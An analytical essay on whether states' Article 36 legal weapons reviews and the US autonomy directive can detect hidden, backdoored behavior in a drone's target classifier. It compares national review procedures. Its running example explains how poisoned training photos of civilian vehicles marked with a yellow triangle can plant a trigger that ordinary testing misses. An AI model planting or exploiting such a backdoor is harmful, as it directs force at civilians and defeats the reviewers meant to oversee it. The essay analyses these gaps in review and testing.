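# Can legal weapons reviews certify that a learned system has no hidden behavior?

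## What a weapons review is and what a hidden behavior is

A legal weapons review is a state's own check of whether using a new weapon would break international law. Officials carry it out, usually under a defense ministry and mostly in secret, before the weapon reaches the troops. Sweden and the United States set up formal procedures in 1974, when the weapons were shells, mines and missiles, whose behavior engineers could specify on paper and measure on a range. Some newer weapons contain a learned system, whose behavior comes from numbers set by training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a system can pass every test and then act quite differently when it receives one particular input. Whether a legal review could rule out this kind of hidden behavior depends on what the law requires of the reviewer, and on how the behavior gets into a model and goes undetected.

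### The duty in Article 36

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

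The duty to review begins at the study stage and covers purchases as well as a state's own designs. A buyer has to do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's view or another government's, according to Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006) in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, the handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war. "Means" of warfare includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*, counts software that picks out targets for human analysts as a means of warfare even where a person makes the final decision, but excludes software that only helps an aircraft navigate. "Any other" international law includes human rights and environmental treaties as well as the laws of war.

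The reviewer first looks for a specific ban, such as those on poison or blinding lasers. If there is none, the general rules apply. Nobody may use a weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, or one that its users cannot direct at a specific military target. Commanders must also distinguish fighters from civilians in each attack, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. They normally make those judgments at the time of the attack, but Buchan argues that the reviewer should still ask whether the weapon makes these rules harder to follow. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be used unlawfully.

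More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but far fewer seem to carry out weapons reviews. The ICRC knew of nine states with review procedures in 2006. An estimate from July 2019, which Buchan was still repeating in 2026, put the number at fewer than twenty. Writing around 2021, Jevglevskaja found at least twenty in *International Law and Weapons Review*, but seven of those twenty were counted because they had described their own practice in arms-control talks. A state's assurance that it complies is weaker evidence than a published procedure, though Denmark, one of the seven, has since published one. Some reviews may also be secret and therefore missing from every count. Governments have become a little more willing to discuss their reviews with each other. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarizes a meeting in Geneva that March at which government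 experts presented their national practices.

Two of the states that review weapons are not parties to the Protocol. The United States does so as a matter of policy, and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel, which first described its approach publicly in 2016, calls reviews the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it does not accept a customary duty either. The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. Buchan partly accepts this. On that reading, a state outside the Protocol must check a weapon before fielding it, and only against the laws of war, whereas review under Article 36 starts at the study stage and covers all international law.

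A review usually ends in approval, conditional approval or refusal. Conditional approval means the weapon is lawful only within stated limits, which the military then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it with a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it works well. The reviewer can also ask for design changes before approving anything. If the law prohibits the weapon outright, Lawand and colleagues hold that its development or purchase should stop as a matter of law.

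### How a behavior can hide in a trained model

Suppose an army wants to buy an armed drone. Its camera photographs vehicles, and a model called a classifier labels each one "military" or "civilian". The drone fires only at vehicles labeled "military". In trials the classifier is right nearly every time. But it labels any vehicle with a small yellow triangle painted on its roof "military", so a school bus with a triangle would become a target.

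That is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because it directs fire at civilians. A triangle that caused tanks to be classified as "civilian" might lead to a lost battle but would not in itself make the weapon unlawful, so the reviewer is responsible for only some hidden behaviors.

To see where the triangle could be hiding, it helps to know how such a classifier comes about. A photograph enters the model as a long list of numbers that record the color and brightness of each dot. The model multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation such as turning negative sums into zero, and repeats this through many layers until two scores remain. The higher score decides the label. There may be millions of weights, and nobody picks them by hand. They start out random. A training program then runs photographs with known labels through the model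 and computes a single number, the loss, that is larger the further the scores are from the right answers. For each weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then adjusts the weight:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

After many repetitions, the weights give the right label for nearly all the training photographs. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss, so any set of weights that does well on those photographs is acceptable, whatever labels it would give other pictures.

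In a program written by hand, the triangle would need its own instruction, such as "if there is a yellow triangle on the roof, return military", and an engineer could find it by reading the program. The classifier's code only multiplies and adds, and it would be identical in a sound classifier and a corrupt one. The two would differ in their weights, where there is usually no single number that represents the triangle. This is one reason people call such systems black boxes. For the lawyer, Buchan concludes, this means that a system may have an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, but without a technical explanation of that record its compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

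The triangle is the *trigger*, the input or circumstance that sets off a hidden behavior. A hidden behavior is one that a model shows only under a particular condition, so ordinary tests miss it. When someone has planted it on purpose, the behavior together with its trigger is a *backdoor*. A date, a location or a phrase in a message could also be a trigger in a system that takes such things as input.

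One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data. Suppose the training set holds 100,000 photographs, and someone at the firm that labels them adds 500 more, showing buses, vans and farm trucks with a yellow triangle on the roof, all labeled "military". The loss on these pictures stays high until training changes the weights so that a triangle moves the score toward "military". No other picture in the set contains a triangle, so none counteracts this change. The person who adds the pictures doesn't need to write code or have access to the finished model. Someone who obtains the finished weights can also plant a backdoor by training them further on their own pictures, and Buchan notes that intruders could tamper with a system during development so that it attacks civilians.

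A stripped-down formula shows why the result is so hard to notice. Let the score for "military" be

score = g + k × m

Here g is the contribution of the vehicle's shape and equipment, m is 1 if the picture contains a triangle and 0 if it does not, and k is how strongly the triangle counts. Without a triangle, the second term is 0, so a classifier with k = 50 gives exactly the same labels as one with k = 0, and a tester could not distinguish them with any number of such pictures. The tester probably could with one picture of a bus with a triangle on it, but would have to think of trying a triangle. In real models, the triangle's effect is spread over many weights, and poisoning may also slightly change the answers on ordinary pictures, though whoever plants a backdoor has good reason to keep that change too small to notice.

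A hidden behavior can arise without a saboteur. If most of the army trucks in the training set came from one depot that paints yellow triangles on their roofs, and no civilian vehicle in the set had one, training could produce much the same classifier without anyone intending it. The classifier would have a hidden behavior but not a backdoor. The danger to the people on the bus would be the same, and so would the drone's ability to distinguish civilians from soldiers. The difference matters to whoever has to look for the problem, because an accidental trigger comes from something in the data, while a saboteur can choose a mark that no tester is likely to think of.

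### Errors, disguises and later learning

Learned systems go wrong in other ways too, and a review that deals with those has not necessarily dealt with the triangle. The most common is ordinary error. The classifier may mistake buses for troop carriers in fog because its training set held few foggy pictures, and Buchan warns that incomplete or biased data can make a system unpredictable in new surroundings. But testers can think to fly the drone in fog, where the mistakes will show up at some rate, and the reviewer can then forbid its use in those conditions. Nobody can write a condition about yellow triangles without already knowing about the triangle. A broad condition, such as direct human control at all times, would still be of some use because a person could check the classifier's label before the drone fires, but the hidden behavior would remain in the system. As the depot example suggests,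 the border between error and hidden behavior is not sharp. It depends on whether ordinary testing would include the condition that brings out the fault.

Buchan describes an attacker who alters the appearance of a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport, which specialists call an evasion attack. From the roadside, this could look just like the triangle, but the model is as its makers intended. The attacker studies it, or one like it, for a weakness that nobody put there. With a backdoor, the attacker tampered with the model earlier and could choose almost any mark as the trigger. If the army trained a new classifier on clean data, the triangle would no longer work, but some disguises probably still would.

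A system that keeps learning in service raises a different problem. Its weights change after the review, so it may acquire an unlawful behavior that it did not have when it was approved. Buchan treats this as a limit on even comprehensive testing, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) considers when a learning tool ought to trigger a review. The triangle behavior does not depend on later learning, and it would be present from the first flight even if an army froze the weights on the day the drone arrived.

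### A legal opinion and a technical certificate

A weapons review produces a legal opinion. Buchan points out that Article 36 does not require a technical review of how efficiently a weapon works, or require reviewers to be technologists. Reviewers need to understand the weapon well enough to apply the law to it, and they rely on test results, and on the engineers who explain them, for the facts. With AI, Buchan says this places a "significant burden" on the engineers, who have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, Buchan expects strict conditions on the weapon's use or a refusal to approve it.

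In their introduction to Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), a set of posts on autonomous weapon systems from a West Point law institute, Rain Liivoja and Sean Watts report that many people in the debate want new law, while many others only want the existing law made clearer. They add that both groups largely accept that AI creates conceptual and methodological problems for weapons reviews.

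Certifying a learned system here means showing, with stated evidence, that a hidden unlawful behavior is absent, or that its probability is below a stated figure. For the drone, the first kind of certificate would establish that no mark makes the classifier label a civilian vehicle "military". The second kind might put the chance that the classifier contains such a behavior below one in ten thousand, and give the evidence for that number. A finding that the classifier labelled 99 percent of the test photographs correctly may well be a good reason for a lawyer to approve the drone, but it is not a certificate of either kind.

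This is a stricter standard than Article 36 sets, so it would be unfair to fault a review just for not meeting it. Nobody proves that a missile will never go astray, either. Its engineers supply a failure rate, which Lawand and colleagues list among the facts a reviewer should weigh. It is more realistic to ask for a similar figure for a classifier too, if someone can explain where it comes from.

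## How the published procedures gather and test evidence

The lawyer who reviews the drone will probably never see it fly, and learns about its classifier from documents and conversations with engineers. The review therefore depends a good deal on who wrote the documents, what they had to include and whether anyone checked them. Nine governments have described their review procedures in enough detail to compare. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent a questionnaire to the responsible authorities in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) summarizes the replies.

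The table below draws on those summaries, so it shows the general procedures as governments described them in 2017. "Not mentioned" means only that the summary does not cover the point, which the state may still address.

| State | Who reviews | Who tests | What the manufacturer supplies | Is reliability considered? | What reopens a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Six-member defense ministry commission, chaired by a lawyer | The commission, if necessary and possible; it may also use other states' results | A technical description, in every case | Not mentioned | New relevant information, or a decision by the head of the legal department |
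| Germany | Defense ministry steering group, led by the legal department | Test and evaluation runs throughout procurement, under a project team | Information from industry experts, which the group can supplement | Yes, in a required statement that also covers remaining risks | Significant modification of the weapon |
| Netherlands | Working group, then a commission; the minister decides | The armed forces, the manufacturer or an outside institute | Technical specifications | Not usually, but possible if someone provides the data | A request, the commission's own initiative, or a date set in the approval |
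| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Mostly the team developing or buying the weapon | Support from suppliers, not itemized | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Norway | Chief of Defence, with a standing committee for difficult cases | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A significant change of circumstances, or new legal obligations |
| Sweden | Independent delegation of legal, technical, medical and military experts | The agency that requests the review arranges the tests | Not mentioned; the requesting agency supplies the file | Not mentioned | Planned modification of the weapon |
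| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defense ministry | The state, if necessary, during acquisition | Documentation | Not mentioned | Modification that alters performance or intended use |
| Britain | Military lawyers at a defense ministry center | The ministry may test independently to check the manufacturer's information | Documentation, alongside that of the armed forces | Not mentioned | Modification for a different use |
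| United States | An authorized lawyer in the part of the Defense Department buying the weapon | An independent test agency in each military department | No general list | No general rule for legal reviews | Modification, depending on its extent |

### Who puts the file together

In Belgium, whoever is in charge of developing or buying a weapon notifies the head of the defense ministry's legal department as early as possible and hands over all available information. The file then goes to the commission unless the department head concludes that the item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. A lawyer chairs the commission, which also includes a secretary from the legal department, a military doctor, and advisers on the law of armed conflict, weapons treaties, and research and technology. The commission always asks for the manufacturer's technical description. The secretary drafts an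 opinion, which the members must normally approve unanimously. The chief of defense receives it with any disagreements explained and usually follows it, though it is not binding.

So the Belgian commission gets most of its information about a weapon from the people who want it. Sweden's delegation likewise works from the requesting agency's file, and in New Zealand the team developing or acquiring the weapon is largely responsible for testing it. This arrangement makes sense because the project team understands the weapon best and doesn't want to spend public money on something that fails. But its interests overlap only partly with the reviewer's. A team buying the drone will want to know how many enemy tanks it finds, and a fault that shows up only on civilian vehicles with a yellow triangle on the roof would not change that number.

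Some reviewers are more independent of the organizations that buy weapons than others. Sweden's delegation is a separate public authority whose members are chosen by the government, and it reports to the government every year. Yet its arms technology experts come from the Defence Materiel Administration and the Defence Research Agency, which must also submit their own weapon projects to it. In the Netherlands, the chief of defense chairs the commission, and the head of the organization that buys the equipment is a member. It may be hard for a small country to find people who understand the equipment but have no connection with buying it. *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, lists the independence of reviewers as one of six recurring themes in the written submissions that states made to the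 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023.

Britain has an unusual final safeguard. Before the military lawyers sign their advice, the experts they consulted must confirm that it reports their information correctly, and a second lawyer then reads it. These checks should catch cases where a lawyer has misunderstood an engineer, but they cannot reveal anything the engineer did not know.

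The American arrangement is looser than the others. Defense Department policy requires an authorized lawyer to review each weapon, but the Army, Navy and Air Force write their own review rules, and the policy does not generally prescribe what information the lawyer must consider. The lawyers support the purchasing process but do not run it. They often share their reviews with colleagues in other services and ask other legal offices to agree with their conclusions. A service that wants to buy a weapon another service has already reviewed still needs its own legal opinion.

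How early the lawyer joins also affects what evidence the lawyer can get. Swiss reviews begin while officials are drafting the specifications, and the final decision to buy requires a positive legal finding. Germany tries to start as early as possible in a project and can divide a complicated review into phases that follow the weapon's development. The Swedish delegation encourages early review but has to wait for a request. Timing could make a large difference for a learned system, because a lawyer who joins while the ministry is still writing its specifications can ask it to insist on access to the training data. The manufacturer has much less reason to agree once the state has bought the system.

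Some countries can shorten these reviews in wartime. Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand each have a fast track for urgent needs. In Belgium, if troops abroad have to use another country's ammunition and the commission cannot meet in time, legal advisers can assess the ammunition on their own. The United States has a fast track for buying weapons but not for their legal review. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* includes an argument that the speed of innovation at the front in Ukraine strains American weapons review policy. Planting a trigger in a model takes some preparation, but finding one also takes time, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to accept whatever file they receive.

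### Who runs the tests

Few of the lawyers in these procedures have their own test facilities. Usually, engineers and soldiers find out what the weapon does, and lawyers decide whether the law allows it. The procedures differ in how much the lawyers can do if they don't trust the engineers' results.

The Dutch review commission has the most options on paper. It starts with the manufacturer's technical specifications, giving them more or less weight depending on the kind of weapon and previous experience with the company. At a minimum, the company's data are checked against open sources. If the commission wants more and cannot do specialist tests itself, it can ask the service that will receive the weapon to test it, have the manufacturer run tests to the commission's requirements, or go to a scientific institute such as the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. Time and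 money limit all three options.

The Netherlands never relies solely on a manufacturer's assurance that its product complies with international law, and makes its own legal assessment. It can, however, take another state's review as an assurance if that state backs it up or if the Dutch know from experience how that state conducts its reviews. Belgium may also use other states' test results, and New Zealand considers how other states have used and reviewed a weapon. This saves small armed forces from repeating expensive trials, and it is quite sensible for a shell, since shells of the same design should behave much the same whichever army fires them. Sharing results is riskier with the drone, because if five governments rely on the same trials and the testers never painted a triangle on a bus, none of the five has evidence from them of how the drone responds to one.

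Belgium can carry out its own tests, and so can Switzerland during acquisition. British officials may run independent tests to verify what the manufacturer told them. Each state decides whether it needs these tests, so the protection depends on an official becoming suspicious. A well-hidden backdoor gives officials little reason to be suspicious, and repeating the manufacturer's trials on similar vehicles would not expose it.

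In Sweden, by contrast, the agency that requests a review is responsible for making sure that the relevant tests have taken place, and the delegation can ask for more information if the results fall short of scientific criteria or are hard to interpret. A delegation with technical experts could use this power to ask, for example, how the testers chose their pictures and which kinds of vehicle they left out. But the delegation is still judging tests that other people designed. Boulanin and Verbruggen also describe the power as applying to poor or unclear results, so it would not cover clear, well-documented trials with no triangle in them.

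New Zealand seeks independent research and testing where appropriate and within its defense force's capacity. Its reviewers must also consider the weapon's use in all likely operational environments. This helps testers plan for fog and darkness, but it covers an odd mark on a roof only if the tester thinks one is likely. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that New Zealand did not seem to have national standards for testing or validating weapon systems. Norway's entry has nothing on testing, although the country's defense research institute has a seat on the advisory committee.

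American weapons go through by far the most elaborate testing of the nine. Each military department must have an independent agency that plans and runs operational tests, in which the weapon faces a realistic simulated threat. The Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programs. The tests inform decisions about whether a program should move to its next phase and whether the weapon is worth the money. The department told SIPRI that it regards testing as "prudent military practice" and does not generally do it out of a sense that international law requires it.

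That statement matters legally because customary law grows out of what states do when they believe they are legally bound to do it. A state that tests its weapons for practical reasons is therefore not helping to create a duty to test. If testing is a matter of prudence, commanders and budget officials in the department also decide how much is enough, and a lawyer who wanted a search for triggers would have to persuade them to pay for it. But even without a legal duty, an army has strong practical reasons to look for backdoors, since a saboteur who can make the drone fire at buses could probably make it ignore tanks.

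### What the tests are meant to show

The testing for legal reviews that Boulanin and Verbruggen describe in detail mostly concerns a weapon's effects on the human body. The ballistics department of the Belgian Royal Military Academy fires non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for a person and runs numerical models of the impact. Based on the results, the Belgian commission suggested lawful ways to use such weapons and recommended guidelines on safe distances. American policy requires data on the human effects of non-lethal weapons to support their legal review, an exception to the general rule that the lawyer's sources are not specified. Germany asks for a description of the weapon's environmental effects and, where relevant, medical opinions.

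This is to be expected of procedures that grew up around the ban on unnecessary suffering. The Belgian and Dutch commissions both reserve a seat for a senior medical officer. Neither reserves one for a software specialist, though Belgium has its adviser on research and technology, and the Dutch working group frequently consults the ministry's experts on particular technologies. In the drone's case, the missile's effect on a vehicle is well understood, and the legal difficulty is which vehicles the drone picks. A reviewer with a complete medical and environmental file could still know almost nothing about which ones it would pick.

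The closest thing to evidence on the subject is reliability, meaning how often the weapon does what it should under given conditions. German reviewers must receive a complete technical description of the weapon, including its intended use, actual effects and reliability. If applicable, the description must also cover the risks that remain when soldiers use the weapon as intended. This last requirement is the most relevant to the drone. If the drone fires at a school bus because the bus has a triangle on its roof, nobody has misused it, so that risk would belong in the German file. But an engineer who doesn't know about the triangle will leave the risk out, report that the classifier labels 99 percent of vehicles correctly, perhaps add a warning about fog, and believe the description is complete.

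The Dutch do not usually count reliability as part of the legal review. They gave SIPRI two reasons: the safety of their own personnel already makes reliability critical in procurement, and tight budgets force buyers to choose carefully. This division works well enough for a rifle, because a rifle that jams endangers the soldier holding it, and buyers will check for that anyway. But a classifier's errors can fall on civilians, so its error rate also measures how well the weapon distinguishes civilians from military targets. If the error rate stays in the procurement file, the lawyer lacks the most relevant fact about the weapon. The Dutch commission can take reliability into account if someone supplies the data, and it considers any concerns about targeting that arise from the weapon itself.

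The commission did something of this kind in a published opinion on the APKWS, a kit that adds guidance to an unguided rocket (Rijksoverheid, 2022). It learned from an airworthiness memorandum, a technical paper on whether the equipment is safe to fly, that if the crew set the kit incorrectly while loading the rocket, the guidance would not work and the rocket would follow a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The commission reasoned that such a mistake could cancel the legal advantage of a guided rocket and could also make the weapon indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Strictly speaking, this was outside its remit, because it reviews the weapon as such and not misuse or unskilled handling, but it raised the problem anyway under operational limits.

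This is the division of labor at its best. Technical staff found and recorded a specific condition that turns a lawful weapon into an unlawful one, and the lawyers saw what it meant. The yellow triangle is also such a condition. An engineer can work out what an incorrectly set guidance kit will do from knowing how it is built, but nobody can tell from a description of the classifier's design that the triangle has this effect, so the lawyers would have no memorandum to read.

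The opinion also shows how much can depend on what a reviewer counts as the weapon's use. The commission took its present form in a decree of June 2014, published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014). The minister asked the commission to advise on acquiring, possessing and "every use" of conventional weapons. In practice it leaves out misuse, as Belgium does by looking only at normal and foreseen use. A hidden behavior should still be within the scope of both, since the crew is operating the drone according to the manual and the only misuse was the poisoning of the training data, long before the drone reached the army.

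Even a strict reliability limit would not rule out hidden behavior. A 2008 American policy set such a limit for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area. After 2018, American forces were to use only types that left no more than 1 percent of their armed bomblets unexploded across the intended range of environments. Testers can estimate that percentage by dropping many bomblets and counting the duds. A ministry could set a similar limit on the share of civilian vehicles that the drone labels "military", but the classifier might pass comfortably and still have the triangle behavior.

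Some officials expect that reviews will also improve reliability by influencing how manufacturers design their products. At a United Nations event in October 2024, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, argued that manufacturers build their products around the results of legal reviews and the parameters those reviews identify, according to *Side event shines a light on the benefits of voluntary information sharing* (2024), published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). If he is right, a reviewer who started asking for evidence about triggers for hidden behavior could change what companies test for.

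### No general procedure mentions a test for hidden behavior

None of the nine summaries mentions a test for hidden behavior in software. They hardly mention software in connection with the evidence for a review, and only the United States' entry lists software developers, alongside safety officers and engineers, among the experts who might contribute. The nine procedures are general ones that a missile, a rifle or a drone would all have to pass, and the United States, Britain and Australia have added further rules for autonomous or AI weapons.

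The finding is limited because each entry condenses a government's answers to a questionnaire into a few pages, and the regulations behind it are longer. A test agency may also have technical manuals that the lawyers did not think to mention. Few of the people filling in the questionnaire in 2017 would have been thinking about poisoned training data. So it is quite possible that some state looks for backdoors in its software without having told SIPRI. The entries do establish that no state presented such a search as a normal part of its legal review.

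Nothing in the published procedures suggests that a reviewer would be forbidden to ask for a search for hidden triggers. The Dutch commission could include one in the tests it sets for a manufacturer, or give the job to an outside institute, which would be better if the manufacturer's own staff were under suspicion. Germany's steering group can ask for further expertise from inside or outside the armed forces at any time, and Belgium could order a test of its own. Several countries therefore have the legal power to search for triggers, but no instruction to use it. Whether anyone examines the drone for a trigger then depends on whether the official handling the file has heard of the problem and has money left.

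Later discussions among governments have moved toward the subject but, as far as their public summaries show, have not produced a common test. Australia convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. The first produced a list of 30 "elements of possible good practice", which Sanders and Cavdarski still called nascent a year later. The law blog barnoldlaw (2024), in *Weapons*, reprints the introduction to the report on the second meeting. Experts from eight states attended, including six of the nine that had answered SIPRI: New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. The themes discussed included the security of autonomous weapons, the role of industry and the need to involve several disciplines in a review. All of these would matter for a poisoned classifier, but discussing them does not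 oblige anyone to test.

The national presentations at the Geneva meeting dealt particularly with systems that have autonomous or AI functions, according to the summary of *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The organizers wanted states to improve their own reviews by hearing how others did them. This approach is reasonable and probably faster than negotiating a treaty, but it leaves each government to decide what to adopt because, as Sanders and Cavdarski point out, no international rule prescribes a format or method for reviews. They also found that states' positions had developed very little over the ten years of submissions they read.

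Vincent Boulanin, who co-wrote the SIPRI comparison, spoke at the same UN event as the Dutch ambassador. Seven years after the questionnaire, he still listed technical expertise among reviewers as a challenge, along with designing new ways to assess emerging technology, such as empirical tests of a system's reliability. He was speaking about the field as a whole, so his remarks may not be fair to every state. But someone who has studied these procedures for years would be unlikely to call for new test methods if ministries already had satisfactory ones.

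### How much stays secret

Outsiders can obtain a state's description of its weapons review process far more easily than its completed reviews. American reviews are classified because they contain secret and commercially sensitive information, though the government may share parts of a review when it exports the weapon. Belgian reviews are unclassified, but only officials who need them may see them. Germany decides on access case by case. In Sweden and New Zealand, people can request documents under general public access laws, though Sweden withholds classified ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen record no arrangement for public access to completed reviews in Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

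The Netherlands has changed the most since 2017, when it too restricted its opinions to government employees who needed them. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the secretary of the Dutch commission, described the change for Articles of War in March 2024. In 2019 the commission proposed reviewing all its past opinions to see which it could release. A year later it advised the minister to publish almost all of them, and to publish new ones routinely whenever possible. An open government law that took effect in May 2022 then made publication the default for official information. The rocket opinion is publicly available in Dutch because of these changes.

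The ministry can still withhold information from published opinions to protect national security, relations with other countries or a manufacturer's commercial position, and it can move sensitive details to a classified annex. Boddens Hosang says that only a few opinions needed redactions, and gives manufacturing processes and ingredients as examples of commercial secrets. For a learned system, the nearest equivalents are the training data and the weights, which anyone looking for a planted trigger would also want to examine. A published opinion on the drone might therefore state that the commission had examined the classifier but omit the material needed to judge how well it had done so.

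International law does not require states to publish the outcome of a review. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC pointed out at the UN event that Article 84 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, but that this covers the procedure and not the findings. UNODA was also planning an online portal for states to exchange information on legal reviews, and expected it to be working in 2025. Participation in such exchanges is voluntary.

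It is difficult to tell how closely states follow their own procedures. The nine accounts come from the authorities that run the reviews, and SIPRI's summaries give no figures for how often Belgium has done its own tests or how often the Swedish delegation has rejected tests done by others. Sweden was reviewing only two or three weapons a year in 2017, so even a perfect record would cover few cases. New Zealand had been keeping an internal record of its reviews for less than a decade. One of the few checkable details came from the Dutch, who told SIPRI that they had approved very few weapons without conditions and had extensively rewritten one opinion in 2015 after reconsidering it. Secrecy can also hide good work. The United States may well run searches for backdoors that it has good reason not to describe, since a description would help saboteurs avoid detection.

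## The added rules for AI weapons in the United States, Britain and Australia

The United States, Britain and Australia have all written further rules for weapons with AI or autonomous functions, which a lawyer reviewing the drone there could use alongside the general procedure. The American rules are the most detailed of those made public. They are mainly for engineers, testers and senior officials, and the legal review is one of several requirements. Britain covers these weapons under a general policy on military AI, while Australia has changed the legal review itself.

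### Which American weapons need senior approval

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is meant to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, such as the school bus with a yellow triangle on its roof.

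Senior officials look more closely at weapons that do more by themselves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The drone fires at whatever its classifier labels "military". Under the directive, a general class of targets does not count as a specific group, so the drone is autonomous and needs senior approval.

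If the army changes its procedure so that the classifier only suggests targets and a soldier selects each one, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and no longer needs senior approval. Its weights are the same, though, and the triangle still triggers the hidden behavior. The soldier would probably refuse to fire if the picture clearly showed a school bus, but might well accept the classifier's label if the picture were grainy, there were only a few seconds to decide and the classifier was right 99 percent of the time.

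Some real weapons are also close to this border. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who still made the final decision on each target. A commander cannot later drop that step without specific approval, which the directive requires for any use of an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption.

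Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack equipment, not people. The limit to equipment offers only limited reassurance when the system is learned. If the drone guarded a base and labeled an approaching bus "military", it would in effect treat the bus as equipment, whoever was inside.

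An exemption removes only the senior officials' review. The armed services must still test semi-autonomous and exempt weapons and arrange a legal review of them.

### The two senior reviews

A weapon that is not exempt goes to three senior officials before formal development and to three again before fielding, the point at which troops can use it in operations. The table shows the main points they must verify.

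| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators use appropriate judgment over force | Equipment, doctrine and training have shown that they can |
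| Limits on an attack | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned use take them into account | No separate item |
| Tampering and cyberattack | The design addresses them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
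| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The item on risks to non-targets fits the school bus best, and it appears only in the first review. Formal development normally begins after a preliminary design review, when the classifier may not yet exist in anything close to its final form. The officials can examine how the designers intend the drone to choose targets. But if someone adds the 500 poisoned photographs a year later, the first review will have happened too early to find them. Before fielding, the same concern would have to come up in the test results or the legal review.

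The Department of Defense directive requires the legal review to cover all applicable domestic and international law, but it does not list the test evidence that the lawyer must see. That evidence could reach lawyers through a working group that supports the senior officials and includes representatives of the department's general counsel, its operational test office and its chief digital and AI officer. A lawyer in this group could ask the testers whether anyone had looked for triggers. That would be better than a lawyer reading a file alone, though someone would still have to raise the subject.

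The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". As written, the waiver does not cover the testing rules or the separate duty to carry out a legal review, so an urgently needed drone would be excused only from the senior reviews.

The practical effect of that check is hard to know. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a spokesperson had said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review each time. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that after the 2023 update, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Some of that silence is understandable, because a list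 of reviewed weapons would show an enemy what weapons to expect. But because of it, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever sent a learned system back for more tests.

### What American testers have to look for

The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Engineers first check that the hardware and software match their specification and do their job. The weapon then goes through developmental and operational tests under conditions as realistic as the testers can make them. Together, the checks and tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against enemies who adapt to it, and that failures will be few and limited.

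The directive does not define "sufficient" with a number. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. In principle, this resembles the weaker kind of certificate, which puts the probability of a hidden unlawful behavior below a stated figure. But the directive leaves the figure for others to set, and a threshold for ordinary failures would not automatically cover a hidden behavior.

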